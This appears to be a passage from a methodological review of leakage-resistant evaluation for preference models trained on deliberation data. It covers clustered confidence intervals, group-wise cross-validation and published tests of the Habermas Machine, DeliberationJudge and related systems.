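Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) reported in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* that leakage also affects brain imaging models that use maps of connections between brain regions. A related problem is that scores can fall when scans come from a new site. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* describes a blind challenge to identify autism from brain scans. The best entries had an area under the curve of about 0.80 on the private test set and 0.72 on a site that the organisers added afterwards.

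Repeated records of one person show that a model can exploit who a record came from without being given a label. They cannot show how alike different people's judgements become after a discussion, because recordings of one person share a body and a way of walking, while members of a discussion group may share only the conversation.

The drops in activity recognition scores correspond to moving from a random split to a per-person split in a panel. Those recordings are of separate people, so they can't be used to measure the further drop from holding out whole groups. That drop may well be smaller, because in Kenny's data on how much people liked their partners, the rater's own habits mattered far more than the group.

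### Why the falls differ

The strength of the group effect varies even within one dataset. In the biology class, Chejara and colleagues also rated separate aspects of collaboration. With speaking and typing as inputs, the random forest's error for how well students exchanged knowledge rose from 1.02 under the repeated random split to 1.38 on held-out groups. Its error for the quality of argument fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.77. The groups, inputs and kind of model were the same, so the difference comes from what the model had to predict.

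A preference model's score could likewise fall on some items and stay about the same on others, so an average over all items could hide a large fall on the few on which the groups diverged.

The size of the drop also depends on **what the inputs reveal** about the group or person. The sound of the voices can identify a student group much more easily than a count of common words can, and the random forest's error rose about four times as much with voices as with word counts. Activity recognition shows a similar pattern. In one study that Tello and colleagues review, random folds gave higher accuracy than held-out people in every comparison that used raw acceleration, but in only 11 of the 16 that used just the overall strength of the acceleration.

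A preference model's score should also fall less if its only input is the text of items that every group judged, but none of the studies here tested this on a panel.

**The number of groups** affects how likely a new group is to resemble one in the training data. The three datasets that held up best in the educational audit had 12 to 22 groups, while two of the three that failed had only two or three groups. Ma and Zhang caution that seven datasets are too few to establish a rule. The better datasets also tended to have more records, and their inputs tended to be closer to the outcome, such as marks during a course used to predict whether a student passes it.

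Having many groups doesn't guarantee a small fall, either. In Pebrianto's comparison, scores fell more on the dataset with 89 people. It had three times as many activities to tell apart, and some, such as going up and down stairs, were easy to confuse.

**Training size** can raise or lower the score. With two schools of 423 and 226 students, holding out the larger one leaves 226 students for training, compared with about 519 under a random split. Some of the fall in score may come from having less data. With 22 course cohorts, holding out one leaves about 95% of the records for training on average, compared with 80% under the random split. The score on new cohorts was lower even though the model had more training data.

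In the biology class, leave-one-group-out removed an average of 65 windows from training, while ten random folds would remove about 33 at a time. To separate the effect of having less training data from the effect of holding out whole groups, an analyst can shrink the random split's training set to match the grouped one. For a panel of eight groups of five, both splits would then train on 700 judgements.

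**The choice of score** can create a fall even when the predictions are just as accurate. R² is one minus the model's squared error divided by the variance of the outcomes in the test set. Suppose the total variance is 1, of which 0.2 lies between groups, and the model's squared error is 0.5 under both splits. Under a random split, R² is 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.50. Testing on a single held-out group removes the variance between groups, leaving 0.8, so R² falls to 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375.

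This may explain part of the fall for online courses, if Ma and Zhang calculated R² in this usual way. A model that classified the same students had an area under the curve of 0.910 under random splits and 0.920 on new cohorts, so it ranked students who passed above those who did not at least as well on new cohorts. Plain accuracy on choices between two replies avoids this problem with R² because it does not divide by the group's own variance.

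## How precise is the score when there are only a few groups?

Several scores in the previous section came from only two, three or five held-out groups, and other groups might have given quite different results. How precisely a score estimates performance on new groups depends far more on the number of groups in the test than on the number of judgements.

### The design effect

The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average, compared with the same number of independent observations:

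design effect = 1 + (m − 1) rho,

where m is the number of judgements in each group and rho is the intraclass correlation. Dividing the total number of judgements by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent judgements that would be equally informative.

In the running example, m is 100, because each group has five people who each judge 20 pairs. The average is the model's accuracy, so rho is the correlation within a group between whether the model's predictions are correct, not between the judgements themselves. It is positive if the model does better on some groups than on others. With a rho of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 800 judgements give about as much precision as 134 independent ones.

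Collecting more judgements from the same groups soon stops helping, because one group can never be worth more than 1/rho independent judgements, or 20 in this case. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of judgements from one cluster that would match n independent ones:

n(1 − rho) / (1 − n rho).

With a rho of 0.05, it takes 19 judgements to match 10 independent ones, 57 to match 15, and 361 to match 19, and no number can match 20. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found a similar ceiling when language models rated one item repeatedly. For the most correlated model, ten ratings were equivalent to 1.116 independent ones, and twenty were equivalent to 1.123.

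The formula applies to an average over clusters of equal size. If sizes differ a little, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests using the mean size for m, or the largest size to be cautious. The effective sample size also depends on the statistic, even for the same data. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) studied cut-offs below which a given share of sentence scores should fall. Sampling whole documents instead of single sentences reduced the effective sample size by a factor of 3.1 for an 80% cut-off, but only 1.6 for a 95% cut-off.

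### An interval from eight groups

Suppose an analyst tests another preference model on the eight groups and gets accuracies of 0.71, 0.58, 0.66, 0.62, 0.74, 0.55, 0.69 and 0.61. Their mean is 0.645 and their standard deviation is 0.066, so the standard error of the mean is 0.066/√8 = 0.0234. We multiply this by 2.365, the value from the t distribution for eight observations, to get a 95% interval of 0.645 ± 0.055, or about 0.59 to 0.70. The usual multiplier of 1.96 would make the interval too narrow, because eight scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

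If the analyst treats all 800 judgements as independent, the standard error is √(0.645 × 0.355/800) = 0.0169, and the interval is about 0.61 to 0.68, which is 40% narrower.

Comparing the two standard errors gives a design effect of (0.0234/0.0169)², or about 1.9, and an effective sample size of about 420. The corresponding correlation, rho, is only 0.009, but it nearly doubles the variance because each group supplies 100 judgements.

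Correcting only the sample size still leaves the interval too narrow. With 420 judgements and a multiplier of 1.96, it would be 0.60 to 0.69. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, ran simulations of text classifiers tested on several texts from each person. Formula-based intervals were accurate only with both the effective sample size and the right multiplier for the number of clusters. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) adds that putting an effective sample size into a formula for independent yes-or-no outcomes is only an approximation, and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

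The interval of 0.59 to 0.70 also does not account for the 20 pairs being a small sample, so it applies only to new groups judging those same pairs.

### Why even the wider interval is approximate

The t interval assumes that the eight scores are independent. But any two of the eight models share six of their seven training groups, so one unusual group can lower several scores at once.

Let s² be the variance of one group's score and c the covariance between two groups' scores. The variance of the average over G groups is then

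(s² − c)/G + c.

We can estimate only s² − c from the spread of the scores, because anything that raises every score equally leaves the differences between them unchanged. The t interval therefore leaves out the final c. If the correlation between scores were 0.05, the true standard error would be 0.028 instead of 0.023, and the interval would be about 0.58 to 0.71. If c were negative, the t interval would be too wide.

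Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the variance of a cross-validation score is unbiased for every distribution of the data. An analyst therefore has to make further assumptions or fit more models.

The usual intervals, which treat held-out errors as independent, can be much too narrow. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, simulated datasets of 90 observations with 1,000 input variables. The usual 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity* (2026) found a similar problem for cross-fitting, a related method, when intervals ignored the correlation between folds.

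Bates and colleagues also proved that, for ordinary linear regression, the cross-validated score is independent, given the inputs, of the true error of the model fitted to all the data. The score is better understood as an estimate of the average error of models fitted to many datasets of the same size. In simulations with logistic regression, the score was only weakly related to the particular model's error. An accuracy of 0.645 is therefore weak evidence about whether this panel produced an unusually good or bad model.

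Bates and colleagues propose a form of nested cross-validation to get better intervals. It differs from the nested procedure for choosing settings. The analyst sets aside one fold, cross-validates on the rest, and compares the result with the average error on that fold. The analyst then squares the difference, subtracts the part due to chance in that fold, and averages over many random splits to estimate how far off cross-validation tends to be. In simulations with 90 observations, the new intervals missed 13% of the time, compared with 28% for the usual ones, and were about 1.5 times as wide.

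The method assumes independent observations, so each group in a panel would have to count as one observation. The analyst would also have to hold out at least two groups at a time, because one score is not enough to estimate how much groups vary. Eight groups form 28 pairs, and each pair requires seven fits, for a total of 196 fits.

Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, instead estimate the performance of one trained model. They score it on its own test set, then train and test more models on other random splits of the same data. They use a random-effects model, which assumes that the trained models' true performances vary around a common mean. Their estimate is a weighted average of the original model's score and the mean score, with more weight on whichever is more reliable.

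Suppose the model's own score is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.04, and true accuracies vary around 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The score gets a weight of 1/0.04² = 625 and the 0.65 average gets 1/0.02² = 2,500, so the estimate is 0.64. In simulations, Pan and colleagues' 95% intervals contained the true value between 85% and 95% of the time. This method also assumes independent observations, so applying it to individual judgements from a panel would overstate the precision.

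Repeating cross-validation with new random folds doesn't solve the problem. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) shows that the spread of repeated results reflects only the random assignment to folds, which is a negligible part of the uncertainty in large samples. The usual formula misses the part that comes from training, which can be positive or negative and made up 45% of the variance in one of the paper's simulations.

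O'Connell and Speiser also find that, under ordinary conditions, leaving out one observation at a time gives scores with the lowest variance of any number of folds, partly because there is only one way to split the data like this. This contradicts the common view that such scores are unusually unstable, and it weakens Little's objection to leaving out one person at a time. However, their theory assumes independent observations and their smallest simulated samples had 250, so their finding only loosely supports leaving out one group in eight.

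### Resampling whole groups

Another way to calculate an interval is the group bootstrap. The analyst draws eight groups at random from the original eight, with replacement, so some groups appear more than once and others not at all, and then averages their scores. After repeating the draw and the averaging a few thousand times, the analyst takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. Drawing individual judgements instead of groups would give roughly the same narrow interval as assuming that the judgements are independent.

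With the eight scores above, the group bootstrap gives an interval of about 0.60 to 0.69, which is narrower than the t interval because the bootstrap slightly underestimates the variance and doesn't account for the uncertainty in estimating it from only eight values. The simplest cluster-based standard error divides the squared deviations by G instead of G − 1, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives an interval with the same two problems. The table shows how often this "95%" interval would contain the true average if group scores were independent and normally distributed.

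| Number of groups | Actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 8 | 89% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 40 | 94% |

Using the t multiplier and dividing by G − 1 would restore 95% coverage under these assumptions, though neither correction accounts for shared training data.

Anglin compared this kind of bootstrap with a hierarchical one, which resamples people and then resamples each person's texts. The hierarchical version was more accurate when people had written a moderate number of texts, but its intervals were too wide when they had written only a few. For a panel, the equivalent would be to resample groups and then the judgements within each group.

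Both versions can reuse the scores from the original eight models, which takes little compute but ignores variation from training. An analyst who refits the models on each resample has to keep all copies of a group in the same fold so that the same group doesn't appear in both the training and test data.

### Comparing two models group by group

Some groups are harder for any model to predict, so two models' scores tend to rise and fall together across groups. Comparing the models within each group removes this shared variation. For example, the analyst could compare the preference model in each group with a baseline that predicts the reply most people in the training groups chose.

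| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.645 |
| Baseline | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.030 |

The baseline's interval is 0.57 to 0.66, which overlaps heavily with the preference model's 0.59 to 0.70. But the paired differences between their scores have a standard deviation of only 0.024, so the t interval for the mean difference is 0.01 to 0.05. Karim and Hossain also use paired differences, and point out that checking whether separate intervals overlap is not a valid test when two scores are correlated. They warn that an interval over repeated random splits of one dataset gets narrower just because the analyst runs more repeats. For a claim about new groups,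 the sample size is the number of groups, however many times the data are split.

Before recruiting a panel, an organiser can estimate the smallest true difference that a test would detect 80% of the time. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which reports an experiment on automated code editing, gives a formula for this. In the example, the smallest detectable difference is (2.365 + 0.896) × 0.024/√8, or about 0.028. Detecting a difference of one percentage point would take about 47 groups.

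Paired intervals can fail when two models are very similar. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (Bayle, Janson and Mackey, 2025) compares two versions of the lasso, a regression method that penalises large weights. The versions had slightly different penalties. Cross-validation intervals worked well for each version's error but missed the true difference between them far too often. As the data grew, the variation that the interval measured shrank faster than the instability it did not capture. Ridge regression, a similar method, did not have this problem.

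Bayle and colleagues offer a safer but much wider interval for the difference between the models. The analyst calculates a 97.5% interval for each model, then takes the smallest and largest differences that the two intervals allow. In the example, this gives −0.09 to 0.15, which no longer rules out that the baseline is better. The method also needs a valid interval for each model, which is difficult to get with eight groups.

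### Many small groups or a few large ones

With 100 independent judgements per group, chance alone would produce about half the variance among the eight groups' scores. Having the same groups judge more pairs can reduce only this half. Doubling the number of judgements per group would reduce the margin of error from 5.5 percentage points to about 4.7, and an unlimited number would reduce it to 3.8. Doubling the number of groups instead would reduce it to 3.5.

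For a fixed number of people, many small groups therefore give a more precise score than a few large ones. Suppose an organiser can recruit 120 people. For each person, we calculate the share of judgements that the model predicts correctly. Assume these shares have a standard deviation of 0.12 and a within-group correlation of 0.10. In the design effect, m is now the number of people per group.

| Groups | People per group | Effective number of people | 95% margin of error |
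|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 100 | 2.4 points |
| 24 | 5 | 86 | 2.7 points |
| 12 | 10 | 63 | 3.3 points |
| 6 | 20 | 41 | 4.8 points |
| 3 | 40 | 24 | 10.4 points |

Training on more groups can also improve the model. If rho between members' ratings is 0.10 and the model predicts each item's average, the earlier formula implies that training on 24 groups of 5 adds 0.012 to the squared error for a new group, compared with 0.024 for 6 groups of 20.

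The table assumes that the correlation is the same for every group size, but three people may influence one another more strongly than twenty do. Splitting people into smaller groups also requires more moderators and exposes each person to fewer views. If the model has to predict what people think after discussing a question in groups of twelve, even a large number of groups of three would be a poor test. The case for small groups is strongest when the organiser could reasonably use either of two sizes, such as five or ten.

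### Showing every group's score

An analyst should publish every group's score and size as well as the average. Readers can then calculate an interval and see whether one group accounts for most of the result. In the biology class, the talkative but off-topic group accounted for part of the error.

If the model were equally accurate on every group and judgements were independent, about 95% of scores based on 100 judgements each would fall between 0.55 and 0.74. The eight scores cover almost exactly this range, so they are only weak evidence that some groups are harder to predict than others.

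The model's accuracy on one new group is also much less certain than its average accuracy over many groups. Under the same assumptions as the t interval, the 95% range for the next group's score is 0.645 ± 2.365 × 0.066 × √(1 + 1/8), or about 0.48 to 0.81. A company that uses the model on one new group could therefore find that it does no better than chance.

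## Have preference models trained on deliberation been tested on new groups?

Preference models trained on deliberation have been only partly tested on new groups. Two DeepMind systems that draft statements for small groups have worked with groups that supplied none of their training data, and one also has an accuracy score from such groups. But the members of those groups wrote in private and did not talk to one another, and neither article compares splitting the data by person with holding out whole groups. Most other tests in this area concern new questions or missing votes.

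The evidence comes from offline scores and live trials. An offline score measures how well a model predicts judgements that people have already given. In a live trial, new people use the finished system and judge its output, so their judgements cannot have leaked into training. However, a live trial tests the whole system, not just the preference model. A system could do well because its language model writes well, even if its preference model chose between drafts at random. An offline score isolates the preference model, but it shows how well the model predicts the judgements of new groups only if the test judgements came from new groups.

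### Statements drafted for small groups

In 2022, Bakker and colleagues built a reward model that predicts how much a person would agree with a statement drafted from their group's opinions. The study had 3,211 participants in 746 groups. Of these participants, 1,524 supplied training data and the other 1,687 took part in evaluations.

Participants waited in an online lobby until enough people had arrived to form a group, which then answered four questions. In the main experiments, they never saw each other's opinions, so they could affect one another only through the drafted statements.

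The statements reflect whose opinions went into them. For some drafts, the researchers left out one or two members' opinions without telling anyone. The people left out agreed less with the result, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.21 to 0.73), but rated its quality about the same. Splitting the data by person would therefore leak group effects through the shared statements.

Bakker and colleagues instead split the reward model's data by question, using 80% of questions for training and 20% for validation. This keeps all ratings of a statement in the same set, but it can divide a group's data between the two sets. If the split was random, a group with one question in the validation set had a 99.2% chance (1 − 0.2³) of having at least one of its other three in the training set. The validation set therefore measured performance on new questions, mostly from groups that were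 also in the training data.

This probably did little harm. Group effects on a single statement could not leak, and a habit of rating everything high cancels out when statements are compared in pairs. A preference that carries across questions, such as one for long statements, could still leak if the model recognised people by their writing. But the researchers used the validation set mainly to decide when to stop training, and they measured the published accuracy on other people.

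They measured that accuracy on ratings from later sessions that compared the finished system with simpler ones. These sessions involved about 170 new groups and two sets of new questions, one with 300 questions on topics that also appeared in training and one with 302 questions from 14 topics that the researchers had kept out of training. The reward model did better than six simple rules, such as always choosing the longest statement, at picking the statement a person preferred. A second round of training data raised its accuracy by about one percentage point.

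This is the closest of the offline scores in this section to a test on held-out groups, since the people, groups, statements and questions were all new. Its precision is unclear because the researchers trained each model only once and show the accuracies without error bars. Each participant rated eight statements per question, which make 28 pairs, so a group of five could contribute up to 560 pairs over four questions. The test therefore had tens of thousands of pairs but only about 170 independent groups. A confidence interval calculated by group would show whether the one-point gain was more than chance.

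The test may also have been easier than the model's real task. The eight statements came from four systems, two of which had no fine-tuning. In use, the reward model chooses among 16 drafts from one fine-tuned system, and those drafts probably differ less in quality.

The live trial gives some evidence about that harder task. One version of the system used the reward model to choose the best of 16 drafts, while another used the same language model to write only one, so any difference between them comes from the reward model's choice. New groups agreed more with the chosen drafts. In the researchers' regression, choosing among drafts raised the odds of a higher rating by about 13% on familiar topics and 30% on unseen ones.

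The regression allowed for differences between people and between questions, but not between groups. On familiar topics, 106 groups answered four questions each from a set of 300, so a typical question had only one or two groups, and allowing for differences between questions probably absorbed much of the group effect. Still, the result on familiar topics would be statistically insignificant if its standard error were 30% larger, and it is weaker than the result on unseen topics.

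In another live comparison, participants saw their fellow group members' opinions alongside three of the system's drafts. They preferred their favourite draft to their favourite opinion 65% of the time on familiar topics and 59.5% of the time on unseen ones. This supports the system as a whole, but it is little evidence for the reward model itself, because the comparison didn't include a version of the system without one.

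### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues added a round of criticism to this procedure. Group members privately write their opinions, then rate and rank several statements drafted by a system called the Habermas Machine. Each member privately critiques the winning statement, and the system produces revised versions for the group to rank.

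Its personalised reward model predicts a separate ranking for each member from that person's opinion and critique. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the procedure as a simulated election in which a language model generates the candidate drafts and the reward model's predicted rankings serve as votes. A voting rule then combines these rankings to pick one of 16 drafts.

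Members' opinions converge even though they never talk to each other. In the first of three main cohorts, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side of a question rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The more strongly people endorsed the final statement, the more their later position depended on what the others in their group had initially thought. In a separate cohort of 75 groups, members read each other's opinions but saw no drafted statements, and agreement within groups did not change.

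The drafted statements therefore seem to have most of the influence. Members rank the revised statements after they have all read and criticised the same winning statement, so these rankings may depend more on the group than the rankings of the first drafts do. An analyst who wants weaker group effects could train the model on the first rankings alone.

Tessler and colleagues collected training data from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions. Their evaluations used new groups, and some used questions from 12 topics held out of training. They report 5,734 participants in total, though the numbers they list for training and evaluation add up to 5,146.

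In 75 of the new groups, one randomly chosen member acted as mediator. This member had some training and was promised a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. In the three main cohorts (349 groups), participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time.

The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people, recruited by lottery to match the UK population. Participants endorsed the statements about as much as the crowdworkers in the other trials did. However, the researchers chose topics that people in the training data had rated as important. The assembly therefore used familiar topics, and the trials on unseen topics used crowdworkers, so no trial tested a new kind of participant on unseen topics.

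These live results are good evidence that the Habermas Machine works for new groups in the UK, but they do not measure how accurately its reward model predicts a new person's ranking. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the online forum LessWrong, reports an offline comparison from the article's supplement. The 1.4-billion-parameter reward model predicted people's rankings significantly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger model that the researchers had only prompted.

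The meaning of this comparison depends on whose rankings the researchers used. Gemini had not trained on any of the study's data, so leakage could help only the reward model. If the rankings came from the evaluation groups, the reward model's lead would carry over to new groups, but if they came from groups whose other judgements were in the training data, part of the lead could come from leakage. The article's summary of its methods does not describe how the researchers divided the reward model's data. According to the explainer, each round of training used new participants, which prevents overlap between rounds but not within one.

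### Summaries of many opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationJudge, a model that predicts how a person would rate a summary of public opinion. It gives separate scores for how well the summary represents the person's view, how informative and neutral it is, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

The training data came from 4,500 people, who each wrote an opinion on one of ten questions, rated one summary and compared it with another. They did not deliberate in the usual sense, since they had no contact with one another, but six people rated each of the 750 summaries.

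The researchers randomly assigned four-fifths of these records to training. Each person supplied only one record, so nobody appears in both the training and test sets, but the same summaries do. For a typical test record, four of the other five ratings of the same summary are in training, and the chance that none are is about 1 in 3,000.

The model can therefore score well partly by learning how other people rated the same summary. If differences between summaries account for 10% of the variation in ratings, then by the earlier formula, a model that only repeated the average of the four other ratings would explain 3% of the variance, a correlation of about 0.18, even though it could not judge a new summary. About a third of the variation would have to lie between summaries for such a model to reach the 0.47 that DeliberationJudge scored for representativeness, so this leakage probably explains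 only part of that score.

The researchers then tested the model on two new questions, about banning phones in schools and about flexible work. For each question they collected new opinions, generated new summaries and recruited 100 more people to rate them. They also tested a version of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on the same training data. The table shows the rank correlations between the models' predictions and people's ratings.

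| Model and questions | Representativeness | Informativeness | Neutrality | Policy approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeliberationJudge, original questions | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| DeliberationJudge, new questions | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1, original questions | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1, new questions | 0.16 | −0.004 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

According to the paper, GPT-4.1's scores fell by a factor of about 2 to 30. The factor of 30 is for informativeness, but it means little because the correlation there dropped to just below zero.

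Testing on new people probably didn't cause these drops, because the people in the original test were also new to the model. The questions and the summaries changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The new scores are also imprecise, since with 200 raters a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.14 even if all the ratings are independent. Two questions are also a very small sample of those a public might discuss.

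The researchers use DeliberationJudge to rank 18 language models by their new summaries of opinions on the original ten questions. Neither test matches this use, because the random split tests it on summaries and questions it saw in training, while the second test uses new summaries and new questions. A better match would hold out all six ratings of a summary together, and would also have to remove any training record that compares another summary with the held-out one.

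The random split also affects the comparison with other models. DeliberationJudge's average correlation with human ratings was about 0.48, while the best prompted model reached about 0.20. The prompted models were given no ratings of the test summaries, so leakage could raise only DeliberationJudge's score. The paper reports no scores for prompted models on the two new questions, where the comparison would be fairer.

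DeliberationJudge also ranked the five language models that wrote the summaries similarly to how people did, with a rank correlation of 0.70. With only five models, a random ranking would correlate at least that well with the human one about 12% of the time.

### Votes and ratings without small groups

Some work on public participation uses data from people who never met in small groups. Lequeu and colleagues tested models that fill in missing votes on 14 online consultations, including four new ones with nearly 90,000 participants in total. People on these platforms can influence each other because they read and vote on one another's propositions, but everyone in a consultation belongs to one large population.

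The researchers split the votes in each consultation at random, with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. For each test vote, the training set usually includes other votes by the same person and others on the same proposition. This split suits the platforms' task of filling in missing votes.

The scores are a poor guide to how well the models would predict new participants' votes, and one of the paper's experiments suggests why. On three consultations, the researchers varied how many of each person's votes they gave the model, and balanced accuracy rose consistently with the number of votes. New participants have cast no votes, and most of the models tested need a person's past votes to make any prediction.

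Models that predicted individual votes well could also misrepresent the consultation as a whole. The model with the highest balanced accuracy ranked fifth at keeping each proposition's approval rate within a plausible range. Lequeu and colleagues also measured the largest error in any demographic group's approval of a proposition, which averaged 21.7 percentage points even for the best model. Some of this error is probably noise, because a small group's held-out votes give only a rough approval rate and the measure picks out the largest error.

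Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, chose raters the way a citizens' assembly chooses members, but the raters did not deliberate. The raters came from PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated chatbot replies in their own conversations. The researchers drew a panel of 145 from its 1,394 raters by a lottery designed to match the US population on seven characteristics, such as age and religion. They then trained one language model on the panel's choices and another on everyone's. They trained a third on everyone's choices but gave more weight to people with a higher chance of selection.

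They trained the language models directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, and did not test them on held-out human judgements. Instead, GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on a 75-clause constitution and ranked the models' answers by how well they fitted it. About 1,000 other Americans had proposed the constitution's rules and voted on them online.

The model trained on the panel beat the one trained on everyone in 61.8% of comparisons (95% interval 60.2% to 63.4%), and the weighted model did so in 52.0% (50.6% to 53.4%). Sana and colleagues calculated these intervals by resampling questions, so they show how much the result might change with other questions but not with another panel. The main experiments used only one panel. A different draw of 145 people could have produced a noticeably better or worse model, which testing on more questions would not reveal.

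### What the public data would allow

Researchers could run the missing comparison on the Habermas Machine's public data. *Habermas Machine Dataset*, a short guide to the files, lists people's comparisons of statements, final rankings, ratings of positions and survey answers. If the files do not label the groups, researchers could probably reconstruct them by linking participants who ranked the same drafted statements.

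The analyst could then train a reward model twice on the same amount of data, once splitting by person and once holding out whole groups. The gap between the scores would measure how much the model gains from training on other members' ratings of the same statement. Only one group rated each statement, so some of that gain would come from the statement's general appeal.

The citizens' assembly is better suited to measuring rho, the likeness within groups. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which reuses these data, notes that every group discussed the same nine questions, so the groups are comparable. Members also rated their positions before and after deliberating. With 40 groups of five, the standard error of rho would be about 0.05 for one question when rho is near zero, and about 0.02 for the average over nine if the questions are roughly independent. That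 is precise enough to detect a rise from 0 to 0.10. The analyst would first have to check whether members changed groups between the three weekly sessions, because such moves would link the groups.

The result would still apply to people who influence each other through drafted statements. There is less evidence for groups that talk, as the experts in PolicyPad did. The 500 groups in the data that Shao used exchanged 14,003 messages, but they were solving a logic puzzle, so a model fitted to their answers would mainly predict reasoning rather than preferences.

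The table summarises what each test held back and what its result supports.

| Test | What the model predicts | How people could influence one another | What was new in the test | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues, offline score | Which of two statements a person prefers | Through statements drafted from their group's opinions | People, groups, statements and questions, with some unseen topics | Predicting new UK groups' choices between drafts from several systems |
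| Bakker and colleagues, live trials | The same | The same, and in one comparison by reading each other's opinions | The same | The whole system works for new groups, and choosing drafts with the reward model helps |
| Tessler and colleagues, live trials | How a person ranks statements | Through drafted statements, revised after members' critiques | People, groups and statements, with unseen topics in some trials | The whole system works for new UK groups |
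| DeliberationJudge, random split | How a person rates a summary | No contact | People | Predicting new people's ratings of known summaries |
| DeliberationJudge, new questions | The same | No contact | People, summaries and questions | Weak prediction on two new questions |
| Lequeu and colleagues, random split | Whether a person supports a proposition | By reading each other's propositions | Individual votes | Filling in known participants' missing votes |
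| Sana and colleagues, automated judging | No separate preference model | No group discussion | Questions, and the standard for judging answers | GPT-5.2's view of which answers best fit a public constitution |
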